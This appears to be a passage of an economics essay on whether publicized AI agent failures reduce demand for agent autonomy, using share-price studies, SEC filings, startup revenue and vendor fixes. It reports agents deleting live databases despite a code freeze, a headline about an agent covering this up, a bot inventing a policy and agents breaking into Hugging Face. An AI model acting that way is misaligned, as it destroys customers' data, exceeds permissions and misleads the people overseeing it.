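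Professionals also have their own reputations to protect. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector, or who closely studied people who did. Many worried about AI systems inventing facts. One of the two interviewed about law said that "it is now a little shameful to even just use ChatGPT for legal work". A public-sector interviewee said that there is usually a justification for a person's mistake, such as a colleague's carelessness, but that an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain.

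An employee who has to defend a decision to colleagues may therefore react more strongly to bad publicity than the expected loss to the company would justify. After a famous mishap, nobody can claim that the risk was unknown, so a manager could keep approvals switched on even when removing them would save the company money on average.

That caution can fade once an employer takes responsibility for the choice. Interviewees in all four fields told Yu and colleagues that views of AI had improved as people got used to it, especially where their organization supported its use. One clinician had seen initially uninterested doctors begin to try AI tools, and mentioned that a hospital had recently offered all its clinicians a secure language model. Doctors who use a hospital-approved tool have less to explain if it goes wrong.

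## What share prices and company filings show

Investors have a reason to sell a company's shares as soon as they expect a publicized failure to drive away customers, often months before any loss appears in its accounts. Share prices could therefore give an early estimate of what the failure costs the company. Companies listed in the United States must also tell investors about serious risks, so their filings may show that cost too.

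### Separating the mishap from the market

A share can fall on the day of a mishap for reasons that have nothing to do with it. An event study deals with this by comparing the share's return, meaning its percentage change in price, with the return that the rest of the market would predict. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, explain that an analyst first estimates from an earlier period how the share usually moves with its industry and the broader market. The difference between the actual and predicted return is the abnormal return. If the analyst uses only the broader market, it is

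$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here $R$ is the share's return that day and $R_m$ is the market's. $\beta$ measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and $\alpha$ is the share's usual return on days when the market doesn't move. For example, if $\alpha$ is zero, $\beta$ is 1.2, and the share falls 3% while the market falls 1%, the predicted fall is 1.2% and the abnormal return is −1.8%. Analysts usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days, because news may leak early or take time to spread.

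The share price reaction to a single event is rarely strong evidence. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2 percentage points a day, chance alone moves it by about 3.5 points over three days ($2\sqrt{3}$), enough to hide a 1% loss. Averaging over 120 unrelated events reduces the noise to about 0.3 points, which is low enough to detect an average loss of 1%.

Comparing a company's share price with the market can also remove part of the effect. If a mishap makes investors doubt every AI company, the responsible company's share price might fall 5% and an index full of AI companies might fall 2%. With a $\beta$ of 1, the abnormal return is −3%, although the mishap caused the whole 5% fall. An event study therefore understates damage to the AI industry's reputation unless researchers also examine rivals' share prices.

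### Share prices after AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

The order fits the earlier argument that share prices fall mostly when a failure harms paying customers, since an inaccurate service harms its buyers, while an unfair decision often harms someone else. The difference between small and large firms may be mostly arithmetic, since a \$10 million loss is 1% of a \$1 billion company and 0.001% of a \$1 trillion company. The larger effect in recent years could mean that investors have started to take AI failures more seriously, or that AI has become a bigger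 part of these companies' business. The article appeared before the database deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS, so it offers little evidence of how investors react to agents.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average short-term loss of 21.04% at five US financial companies. Five companies are too few to make that average reliable, because one or two large losses could account for nearly all of it. For example, if each company had one incident and three of them lost 1% each, the other two would have lost about 51% on average. Companies with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker operating cash flow than companies without them. Some may have been struggling already, and other bad news may have reached investors in the same week.

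The same study found that the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. If investors had expected customers to leave for more careful rivals, those rivals' shares should have risen, so a fall is more consistent with the whole industry sharing the blame. But 0.13% is tiny. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck found a larger average fall, 0.176% over three days, around 526 announcements by large European companies, even though those announcements were about using AI and not about failures.

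Share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed its AI risks, according to a study by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026) cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). One explanation is that investors had already lowered the price. If they thought a \$100 million mishap had a 10% chance, they would have taken \$10 million off the company's value beforehand, and the mishap would take off only the other \$90 million. This can't explain a much weaker reaction, though, because investors would have to have given the mishap a 50% chance for the reaction to halve. Companies that disclose their risks may also be larger or better prepared. Or investors may treat a problem the company hadn't warned about as a sign that managers don't understand their own systems, and lower the share price further.

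### The longer record of cyberattacks

Event studies of cyberattacks are a better guide to the likely size of the effect because researchers have run them since 2003. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average company's shares lost 0.7% to 0.9% over three days, about the same as in earlier research. But Maréchal and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had been too confident that such losses were real.

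The problem lies in estimating the noise. Shares swing more widely than usual when there is news, in both directions, so a test based on ordinary days expects too little random movement. Companies that suffer cyberattacks also resemble one another, and many are technology firms whose shares move together. An average correlation of $\bar r$ among $n$ companies multiplies the uncertainty by

$$\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r}$$

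In a subset of 48 companies, the average correlation was only 0.012, but this raises the uncertainty by 25%. Correcting for the wider swings made a larger difference.

The table gives the results as t-statistics, which divide the average loss by its estimated uncertainty. A value between about −2 and 2 could easily be due to chance. The "three-factor" comparison predicts each share's return from the performance of the market, small companies and cheaply valued companies.

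| Comparison | Incidents | Average three-day return | t before correction | t after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw returns above the share's usual level) | 167 | −0.89% | −1.95 | −0.16 |
| Three-factor | 167 | −0.74% | −1.86 | −0.70 |
| Three-factor, allowing for linked errors | 126 | −0.78% | −2.43 | −1.03 |

Cyberattacks may still harm shareholders. The best estimate is a loss of almost 1%, but 167 incidents are too few to distinguish it from zero.

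Data breaches stood out, with an average loss of about 1.3%. This result is tentative because Maréchal and colleagues compared 11 types of incident, and the data breach result passed only the loosest common test of significance in the full sample. If none of the types had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one would pass that test. But the first event study of cyberattacks, by Campbell and colleagues in 2003, also found losses mainly where outsiders got access to confidential data. The average breach cost shareholders \$1.9 billion and the median breach \$105 million, so a few very large companies pull up the average.

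Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *HACKED*, found an even smaller effect in a larger international sample of 1,716 cyberattacks and privacy violations from 2011 to 2022. Returns fell by 0.24% shortly after the news, then recovered to their earlier level in about ten days. Maréchal and colleagues found no such rebound in their data, where shares fell for a few days and then performed about as expected given the market's movements. Akyildirim and colleagues also report that reactions have become stronger over time, but Maréchal and colleagues did not find this.

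An average this small can still include very large losses. Akyildirim and colleagues mention Equifax, a credit reporting agency whose shares fell 33% in the two weeks after it disclosed in September 2017 that hackers had accessed the data of about 143 million people. A vendor deciding whether to take a risk has to consider the small chance of a loss that large as well as the typical loss.

There is also some evidence that customers leave. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno in which breached companies' shares returned 3.5% less over a year, breached banks lost deposits and other breached companies lost sales. Akyildirim and colleagues cite research by Kamiya and colleagues (2021) in which companies responded to attacks by improving risk management and information technology. A breached company can hardly stop storing data, so its main option is to improve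 security, but a company whose agent fails can also give agents less to do.

How much autonomy a vendor should offer depends heavily on how much value it would lose from a public mishap. Suppose a vendor is worth \$1 billion and faces the odds from the earlier example, a 50% yearly chance of a serious mishap and a 50% chance that it becomes public. If a public mishap lowers the vendor's value by 0.8%, as in the research on cyberattacks, it costs \$8 million, and the expected loss is \$2 million a year. Extra autonomy that brings in \$20 million a year is then worth offering if more than a tenth of that revenue is profit. If a public mishap lowers the vendor's value by 21%, as at the five financial companies, the expected loss is about \$53 million a year, more than the extra autonomy could earn at any profit margin. The evidence for the 0.8% figure is much stronger, although it comes from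 attacks by outsiders rather than products that failed on their own.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, must disclose their material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. If publicized AI failures were costing these companies a lot of money, they should eventually disclose it in their filings.

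Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used two of Anthropic's Claude models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or security weaknesses. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on samples of each. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident happened. The table shows whether those reports mentioned the incident's type of risk.

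| When filings mentioned the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Half of the incidents were of a type the company never disclosed, even though the matching was generous. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, so a warning that its AI "may produce errors" could count as disclosing many different failures.

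The overall figure of 50% is misleading for agents because it covers a decade of incidents and many kinds of harm. The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. It also varies by kind of harm. Of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, 98% went undisclosed. Among system failures, which include false output, unreliable systems and security weaknesses, the undisclosed share was only 19% in 2024–26. Most agent failures would fall into that category, so a listed company whose agent fails today has probably warned investors about that kind of failure.

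Companies rarely said more after a failure. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents (1%) led to a revision that mentioned the specific technology, product or harm, and companies themselves reported 33 (1.7%). In January 2026, for example, Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". (Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system follows them.) Allmendinger and colleagues observe that Meta added agents to its warnings without acknowledging that the risk had already materialized.

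In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) used stricter matching and reached a similar result. For 307 incidents at 21 listed companies, they searched each company's main filings from the 12 months after the incident. They found a description of the specific incident in four cases (1.3%) and a directly related legal consequence in three more. They found neither for any of the 57 errors by generative AI. To check their search, they read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents in full and found nothing they had missed. Both studies use the AI Incident Database and are dominated by the same few technology companies, so some of their agreement is to be expected.

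### Whether an unmentioned mishap was cheap

The simplest explanation for so few disclosures is that most AI mishaps cost the company too little to matter. This would also explain why companies disclose failures that could reduce their sales or get them sued, but leave out harms to the public that nobody can make them pay for. In 245 of 383 disclosed incidents concerning the safety and limitations of AI systems, the warnings named the company as the only victim.

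But Allmendinger and colleagues observed only what companies disclosed, and a company may have lost money without disclosing the cause. The loss may also have been too small to matter to a large company but big enough to alarm a smaller one. A \$50 million loss is 50% of yearly revenue for a company with \$100 million in sales, but 0.01% for one with \$500 billion. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents, so most of the sample comes from companies too large for almost any single incident to be material. Amazon and Apple seldom disclosed the relevant type of risk even when their systems had injured workers or failed users.

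Chincholikar and Chawla list further innocent reasons for silence, such as a company's indirect involvement or an announcement it had already made elsewhere. They searched only company filings, not earnings calls, press releases or company blogs, so a post like Railway's explanation of the PocketOS deletion would not have counted.

The growing number of warnings also does not show that AI failures have become more expensive. Companies began to disclose many types of AI risk at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This looks more like a general reaction to AI than a response to particular losses. Similarly, after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies started to warn about cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

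Disclosure can change behaviour, at least when the information is specific. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. General warnings about AI contain no comparable record for investors to act on.

Two of the disclosures that Chincholikar and Chawla found involved large costs, and in both cases the company scaled back an automated system. Zillow, an online property company, reported about \$304 million in charges when it wound down a business that used algorithms to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported \$478 million in connection with suspending and restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car business. Neither case shows that bad news alone made customers reject an autonomous product, although both look like the retreat from autonomy that reputational feedback is supposed to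 cause. Cruise had lost its licence. Zillow's charge was a write-down on homes it had bought, so the company was responding to its own losses and would have had reason to stop even without any publicity.

### Missing companies and the meaning of a share price

The companies closest to the best-known agent mishaps are largely absent from this research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Replit have no listed shares, so event studies can't include them, and the studies of filings leave them out too. Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, with Anthropic also near the top. Of their 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involve no registered company. Air Canada's shares are publicly traded, but the effect of a C\$812 ruling would be too small to distinguish from an airline's ordinary daily price changes.

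The lack of share prices for private companies probably biases the results, though the direction is uncertain. A young company that sells mainly one agent has more to lose from a scandal than Alphabet does, and Song and colleagues' result for small firms is consistent with this. But a private company's managers may feel less immediate pressure because they have no share price that drops within hours of a bad headline. For these companies, revenue is a more direct measure of demand.

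Even a perfect event study would not measure demand for autonomy, because a share price reflects expected profit from every source. Share prices, like sales figures, may not change when customers start requiring approval for an agent's actions but keep paying for the same subscription. A company's share price can also fall because customers switch to a rival whose agent has just as much autonomy.

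A better test would compare vendors whose agents differ in autonomy. If buyers were turning against highly autonomous agents, a widely reported failure at one company should raise the share prices of vendors that sell more restricted agents, relative to those of vendors that sell more autonomous ones. The test would need listed companies that earn most of their money from agents. Alphabet and Microsoft also sell advertising, cloud computing and office software, so even a large shift in demand between their agents and a rival's could be too small to see in their share prices.

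## What sales and use show

Replit has no listed shares, but enough of its sales figures are public to compare its growth before and after July 2025, when its agent deleted SaaStr's live database. Sales kept rising quickly after the deletion, but it is much harder to tell whether they would have risen faster without it.

### Replit before and after the deletion

Startups usually report a run rate, which is current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that took in \$10 million last month has a run rate of \$120 million, even if it took in far less over the past year. The figure is usually unaudited, and companies choose when to announce it, often while they are raising money.

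Figures for Replit come from the company, the research firm Sacra, and a person close to the company. The company's announcements began with a June 2025 post by its chief executive, Amjad Masad, which SaaStr's *The \$10M-\$100M ARR Sprint* describes. Replit (2025) gave a new figure in a September press release about a funding round, and Masad gave another for Business Insider's *Vibe coding startup Replit is projecting \$1 billion in revenue*. Sacra, which covers private companies, publishes estimates but doesn't guarantee their accuracy. Its estimates for Replit appear in *Replit at \$106M ARR* (Asplund, 2025), *Replit at \$253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY* (Asplund), and *Replit passes \$500M/year* (Asplund, 2026). The person close to Replit gave a figure for July 2025 to The Information's *Replit's Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents*.

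| Month | Run rate | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over \$100 million | Masad |
| June 2025 | \$106 million | Sacra (estimate) |
| July 2025 | \$144 million | A person close to Replit |
| September 2025 | \$150 million | Replit |
| October 2025 | \$253 million | Sacra (estimate) |
| Late 2025 | \$240 million | Masad |
| December 2025 | \$300 million | Sacra (estimate) |
| April 2026 | \$525 million | Sacra (estimate) |

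Replit has since said that it is on track for \$1 billion by the end of 2026, according to Platformer.

One way to look for damage is to extend the growth trend from before the deletion and compare later sales with it. Asplund estimated that Replit grew 34.9% a month over the three months to the end of June. After $n$ more months at that rate, a run rate of \$106 million becomes $106 \times 1.349^n$ million.

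The result depends on when Replit reached \$106 million. Sacra's July 2025 report dates the figure to June, but its October update dates it to July.

| | July 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend if \$106 million was the June figure | \$143 million | \$260 million | \$351 million |
| Trend if \$106 million was the July figure | \$106 million | \$193 million | \$260 million |
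| Reported or estimated | \$144 million | \$150 million | \$253 million |

The figure is more likely to belong to June than July, because the earlier report is closer to the events and the trend from June matches the \$144 million that The Information reported for July. In that case, Replit was 28% below trend in October. If the figure belongs to July, Replit was almost exactly on trend in October, and the deletion seems not to have reduced its sales.

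Replit's September figure of \$150 million is below trend on either date, but it was probably out of date when the company published it. If it was current, Replit grew by only 4% in the two months after July and then by 69% in a single month. The same pattern would appear if Replit had passed \$150 million some weeks earlier and kept using the round number in its press release.

The 28% shortfall is also weak evidence of damage from the deletion, because young companies' growth slows as they get larger, and nobody should have expected 34.9% a month to last. At that rate a company becomes 36 times larger in a year, and Replit would have had a run rate of more than \$3.8 billion by June 2026.

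Replit's rival Lovable, which also builds apps from plain-language instructions, is a better guide to how much slowing was normal. Lovable had nothing to do with SaaStr's database, and it was growing by 35.9% a month in mid-2025, slightly faster than Replit. Sacra estimates that its run rate then rose from \$100 million in July to \$250 million in December, so its growth slowed sharply, to about 20% a month.

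Whether Replit grew faster or slower than Lovable over those five months depends on which July figure is correct. If Replit's run rate in July was \$144 million, growing two and a half times, as Lovable did, would have taken it to \$360 million, and Sacra's December estimate is 17% lower than that. If the July run rate was \$106 million, the same growth would have taken it to \$265 million, and the December estimate is 13% higher.

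Better data for July wouldn't fully fix the comparison between Replit and Lovable. Customers who left Replit for Lovable would lower Replit's sales and raise Lovable's, which would exaggerate the gap. And if the deletion made people distrust all such tools, it slowed sales at both companies, and the comparison wouldn't show that damage.

The numbers are also too coarse to reveal a moderate loss. A company that grows by 20% a month and permanently loses a tenth of its sales is only about 17 days behind where it would have been, but Sacra's reports give dates a month apart for when Replit reached \$106 million.

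### Who was paying Replit

A company's revenue can grow even if a news story puts off many new customers, as long as the customers who stay spend more. In mid-2025, according to Asplund, Replit had 175,000 paying customers, who spent an average of about \$575 a year. Business Insider later put the number at more than 150,000, when Replit's revenue run rate was \$240 million. If the number had stayed near 150,000, average spending would have risen to about \$1,600 a year, which would account for all of the growth. However, "more than 150,000" may be an old or cautious figure.

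Replit also kept changing what it sold, and sales from new products can hide losses on old ones. It announced a new autonomous agent in the same press release as the \$150 million figure, and by November 2026 it was offering groups of agents that pursue a goal, such as winning ten business customers, within a set budget (Replit, 2026).

Large organizations should be among the buyers most sensitive to a deleted database, since they have the most to lose. Their share of Replit's revenue rose from 2% in 2025 to 15% in 2026, according to the Arabic-language news site El Badil's *مسعد ينهي شراكة Replit مع Anthropic ويتجه لـ OpenAI*. If those shares apply to Sacra's revenue estimates for December 2025 and April 2026, revenue from large organizations grew from roughly \$6 million to \$79 million. The deletion didn't keep all large buyers away. But Replit had few of them to lose in July 2025, so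 any damage would have been mostly delayed first purchases, which these figures can't show.

Any customers Replit lost also cost it less in profit than in revenue. Replit pays model developers for each task its agent performs, and Asplund put its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs like these, at 23% in July 2025. On a run rate of \$144 million, losing a tenth of sales would have cost about \$3.3 million a year in gross profit. Three months earlier the margin was negative, so losing an average customer would have saved Replit money, at least in the short run. A vendor that sells at a loss in order to grow may worry more about how investors react to a scandal than about losing customers.

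### The customer who came back

Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder and the best-known victim of a Replit agent, wrote after it deleted a company database that he would "never trust" Replit again. On 22 July, four days after announcing the deletion, he posted that he had started using Replit again. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports both statements.

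His reasons were that he had just tried another leading app builder and already knew how Replit worked, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). He wrote that he felt no loyalty to the company and wasn't even a fan of it at that point. He also didn't expect other platforms to be much better, according to Athrappully.

Instead of switching, companies could use all such agents less, and SaaStr at first recommended something close to this. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* advised companies to build prototypes and unimportant apps with these tools and to keep traditional methods for critical systems.

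Lemkin soon went well beyond that advice. SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* describes more than ten apps, which people had used over 750,000 times after 125 days of building. In a later post on SaaStr he called himself "a mass convert". At SaaStr's annual conference in 2026, Masad reacted on stage to the agents that Lemkin's company had built on Replit. One runs SaaStr's marketing and had emailed 331 investors about the event, and another deals with more than 100 sponsors. SaaStr puts the extra Replit charges for the two at about \$257 a month.

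Lemkin is not a neutral source on Replit. The company uses his story in its marketing, and he has given a talk there. According to SaaStr, Replit's chief executive, president and head of revenue all came to its 2026 conference. SaaStr sells sponsorships for the conference, and its accounts of the event don't disclose whether Replit bought one. Even so, Lemkin has given agents built on Replit real work in his own business, where another serious failure would cost him money, and this is better evidence of his confidence in the product than what he writes about it.

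This is still only one customer, and he got unusual treatment. Masad contacted him the morning he posted, promised a refund, and within days announced changes aimed at the problems he had complained about. A customer who lost a database but had no audience would probably have had less reason to return.

At the conference, Masad criticized the industry for having promised, a year earlier, that one prompt could build anything. In SaaStr's summary, this brought in revenue but also drove off "a huge number of people who hit reality, gave up, and never came back". These people left because the product had disappointed them, not because they had read about another customer's database. Replit's run rate still rose steeply over the same period. If losing a huge number of customers had no visible effect on revenue, losing a smaller number scared away by the SaaStr story wouldn't either.

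### Cursor, Cognition and OpenAI

Cursor, the coding tool involved in two of the best-known mishaps, also kept growing after the first of them. In April 2025 its support bot invented a rule about logging in, and some users cancelled. Sacra estimates that Cursor's run rate was \$500 million the following month, about 40 times its level a year earlier. Blasting News' *Replit, Masad e il pivot da un miliardo* (2026) reports that it passed \$2 billion in early 2026, with 60% of revenue coming from large companies. Blasting News is a weak source. The same article predicts that Replit will reach \$1 billion in the first half of 2026, while Replit's own target is the end of the year. But even if the true figure was half as large, Cursor's sales doubled in under a year, and the cancellations did no visible lasting damage.

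The \$2 billion figure dates from before April 2026, when Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's database, so it can't show how customers reacted to the deletion. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cognition Valued at \$78 Billion in New Round* reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, after announcing earlier in the year that it could buy the company for \$60 billion. SpaceX evidently didn't think the deletion had ruined the business. But a company's buyer also considers its staff, technology and future products, and may accept a failure that would worry someone about to connect an agent to a live database.

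Cognition's business grew after the PocketOS deletion and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that these mishaps did not turn companies against autonomous coding agents in general. Cognition sells Devin, an agent that it presents as a member of a customer's engineering team. Cognition (2026) announced on 25 September that its run rate had passed \$1 billion. Bloomberg reports a rise from \$900 million in September to more than \$1.4 billion in December, or at least 55% in about three months.

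Cognition supplied these figures itself, and released the latest alongside a \$3 billion funding round. They make a collapse in demand for such agents very unlikely. Buyers could still be favoring less autonomy, with Devin growing quickly but more restricted products growing faster. Some customers may even have chosen Devin because of what Cursor's agent did at PocketOS. Cursor would then have lost business to an agent no less autonomous than its own.

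OpenAI's sales figures after the Hugging Face break-in are larger and less certain. The Business Times reported in mid-August 2026 that the company's run rate had passed \$40 billion. At the end of September, Axios put its annual recurring revenue near \$70 billion, citing unnamed sources. A company of that size is unlikely to have grown 75% in about seven weeks, so the two reports may be measuring different things. Between the two reports, OpenAI also began releasing a new flagship model, which would have raised sales regardless of the break-in.

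Neither figure is evidence that many customers left. The economic models predict roughly this when a failure harms outsiders rather than paying customers, but sales figures wouldn't show whether any customers restricted their own agents.

### Buyers who pulled back

Some buyers have publicly pulled back from AI agents. In the summer of 2024, McDonald's ended a trial in which an IBM system took spoken orders at more than 100 American drive-throughs. Customers had been posting videos of its mistakes, such as bacon on ice cream, for over a year. But McDonald's had kept the trial running while the videos spread, and it could check the system's accuracy from its own orders, so its own results are a more likely reason for ending the trial than the videos. McDonald's said it still expected to use automated voice ordering, and in 2025 it was preparing AI-assisted drive-throughs with Google's cloud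 business.

In August 2025, Taco Bell was reconsidering its use of voice ordering, which it had at more than 500 drive-throughs. A clip of a customer confusing the system by asking for 18,000 cups of water had gone viral. The chain's head of technology, Dane Mathews, told the Wall Street Journal that his own experiences with the system were mixed and suggested that people might do better at busy restaurants. Taco Bell was deciding where the system worked well enough to keep, whereas a chain that mainly wanted to end the embarrassment would have switched it off everywhere. Publicity may still have made the company more willing to admit the problem.

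Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the clearest case of a buyer reacting to its own results. In early 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents so that customers could always reach a person. No famous failure preceded this change. In late 2025 Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. The company had added people while giving the assistant more work, though many reports described the decision as a reversal.

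These companies had watched their systems handle very large numbers of orders or conversations, so they would learn almost nothing about the error rate from one more viral clip. A clip can still matter if it embarrasses the brand, and fast-food chains care about that more than most buyers of coding agents do. The systems also had narrow jobs, taking orders and answering questions, so the companies' decisions to pull back are weak evidence of how buyers would treat an agent with a broad goal and wide permissions.

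### Buyers who never start

If publicity works mainly by delaying first purchases, as the difference between users and non-users suggested, vendor revenue is a poor measure of its effect. Suppose a vendor with a run rate of \$100 million would have doubled it in six months by adding new customers, but a quarter of those newcomers stay away after a widely reported mishap. The run rate then reaches \$175 million instead of \$200 million, and journalists report that the company grew by 75% despite a scandal. Even the vendor may not know about the missing \$25 million, because someone who reads an article and decides against an agent never opens an account to cancel.

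Surveys of businesses in general are better evidence because they include businesses that buy nothing. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than \$1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months in US Census Bureau data, which were collected with the same question each time. Neither survey shows any sign of a general retreat. McKinsey earns money by advising companies on AI, but the Census Bureau, which has no such interest, also found an increase.

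However, the surveys can't show that publicity had no effect. Without any mishaps, McKinsey's figure might have reached 45%. The Census question covers all kinds of AI, so a firm that gave up an agent but kept a chatbot would still count as a user. A company can also be scaling agents while requiring approval for everything they do. A more useful survey would ask firms why they hold back on agents, often enough to compare the weeks before and after a famous mishap.

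Gartner, a technology research company, made the best-known forecast of buyers giving up on agents. In June 2025, a month before the SaaStr deletion, it predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. That deadline hasn't passed, and growing adoption doesn't refute the forecast. If a company cancelled four of its ten agent projects, close to the rate Gartner predicted, and expanded the other six, McKinsey would still count it among the firms that are scaling agents.

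Gartner expected rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls to cause the cancellations. McKinsey's survey gives some support for unclear business value, since the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37% while the use of agents grew. Cancelling a project because it makes no money is unrelated to deleted databases. Publicity could contribute to cancellations over risk controls, but a count of cancelled projects wouldn't show whether managers learned of the problem from reports about PocketOS or from their own security team.

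## How vendors respond, and whether autonomy shrinks

A vendor whose agent has deleted a customer's database can reassure buyers in several ways, most of which leave the agent about as autonomous as before. The vendor can reduce the agent's autonomy, for instance by making it ask before every command. It can narrow the agent's permissions, so that the agent still works alone but can't reach live data. Or it can make mistakes reversible, so that the customer can restore the data with one click.

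Of these responses, only withdrawing autonomy would suggest that the market is selecting against it. Narrower permissions remove one part of open-ended autonomy, but an agent that can reach only a test database may need fewer approvals. A restore function does not reduce the agent's autonomy.

### How a restore function can increase autonomy

Suppose that letting an agent work without approvals saves \$5 of an engineer's time per task, and that an engineer who reads every command would catch every deletion. Let $p$ be the chance that an unsupervised task ends in a deletion and $C$ the cost of that deletion. By the earlier inequality for buyers, it pays to drop the approvals whenever

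$$5 > p \times C$$

If a deletion costs \$50,000, the buyer stops requiring approvals only when fewer than 1 task in 10,000 causes a deletion. A restore function that cuts the cost to \$500 raises that limit to 1 in 100, so the buyer will let a less reliable agent work without approvals.

Suppose an agent deletes data in 1 task out of 1,000. Without the restore function, deletions during unsupervised work would cost an average of \$50 per task, so the buyer keeps requiring approvals. The restore function lowers the average to 50 cents, so the buyer stops requiring them. The buyer then has more deletions than before but is still better off. A vendor that responds to bad publicity by adding a restore function could therefore end up with more autonomous agents and more mishaps, though most would cost too little to make the news.

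This depends on the restore function working. If it fails one time in twenty, the average deletion costs \$2,975 ($0.95 \times 500 + 0.05 \times 50{,}000$), and the acceptable failure rate rises about 17-fold instead of 100-fold. Most of the remaining cost comes from the rare failed restores, so a buyer should care more about whether backups work than about how quickly they load. Backups also can't reverse some mistakes, such as an agent emailing customer records to a stranger.

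Narrower permissions can also increase autonomy by lowering $p$. If the agent cannot reach the live database, an engineer gains little by approving each command.

### What Replit, Railway and Cursor changed

Replit made its main change within days of the SaaStr deletion. It began giving apps separate databases for development and live use, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* (2025), which links the change to the backlash. Replit first released the feature as a test version for new apps and planned to extend it to everyone. SaaStr, which had called the shared database the biggest of its five problems, credited the new release with addressing many of them.

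Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also described work on one-click restore for whole projects and on staging environments, according to Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters* (2025). He promised a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent but the agent cannot make them. That mode answered Lemkin's complaint that nothing enforced his code freeze.

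Separate databases narrow the agent's permissions, and one-click restore makes its mistakes reversible. The planning-only mode comes closest to withdrawing autonomy, but the user decides when to turn it on and has to turn it off before the agent can build anything. None of these changes required the agent to ask for approval more often.

Replit still separated the two databases in 2026. According to its documentation from that year, *Development and production*, the agent's sessions connect to the development database while the published app uses the live one. But a customer who restores a daily backup of the live database needs Replit's support staff to get back the data it replaced, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. Customers also pay to store a live database's history, and the bill grows with how often the data changes.

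About two months after the deletion, Replit announced a more autonomous agent. Safeguards came first and more autonomy followed, as we would expect from the restore example. But Replit may have planned the new agent long before July, and competition with other app builders would have been reason enough to release it.

Railway's case is better evidence that publicity caused a fix, because Railway had dealt with a similar loss just before the PocketOS one without changing anything. On 13 April 2026, a customer lost a storage volume through the same kind of API request that PocketOS's agent used eleven days later. The customer asked for help on Railway's forum, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as documented, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the dashboard.

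Then Crane's post about PocketOS reached millions of people. By 1 May, Railway had extended the 48-hour window to API requests. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says the company made the change after seeing an AI agent delete a production database. Two losses within two weeks are a clearer sign of a design fault than one, so Railway might have acted without the publicity. But publicity is the most obvious difference between the PocketOS loss, which led to a fix within a week, and the other loss, which did not.

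Railway's customers also put some pressure on the company. One customer, sungkhum, linked to Crane's post in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* (2026) and asked whether Railway planned to fix the weaknesses that had made the damage worse. Another had already added an extra backup system after reading Crane's post. A third thought customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in "a random file like this guy did", and in a further reply someone asked for keys with narrower permissions. These customers wanted better backups and safer keys, and they could get both without giving their agents less to do.

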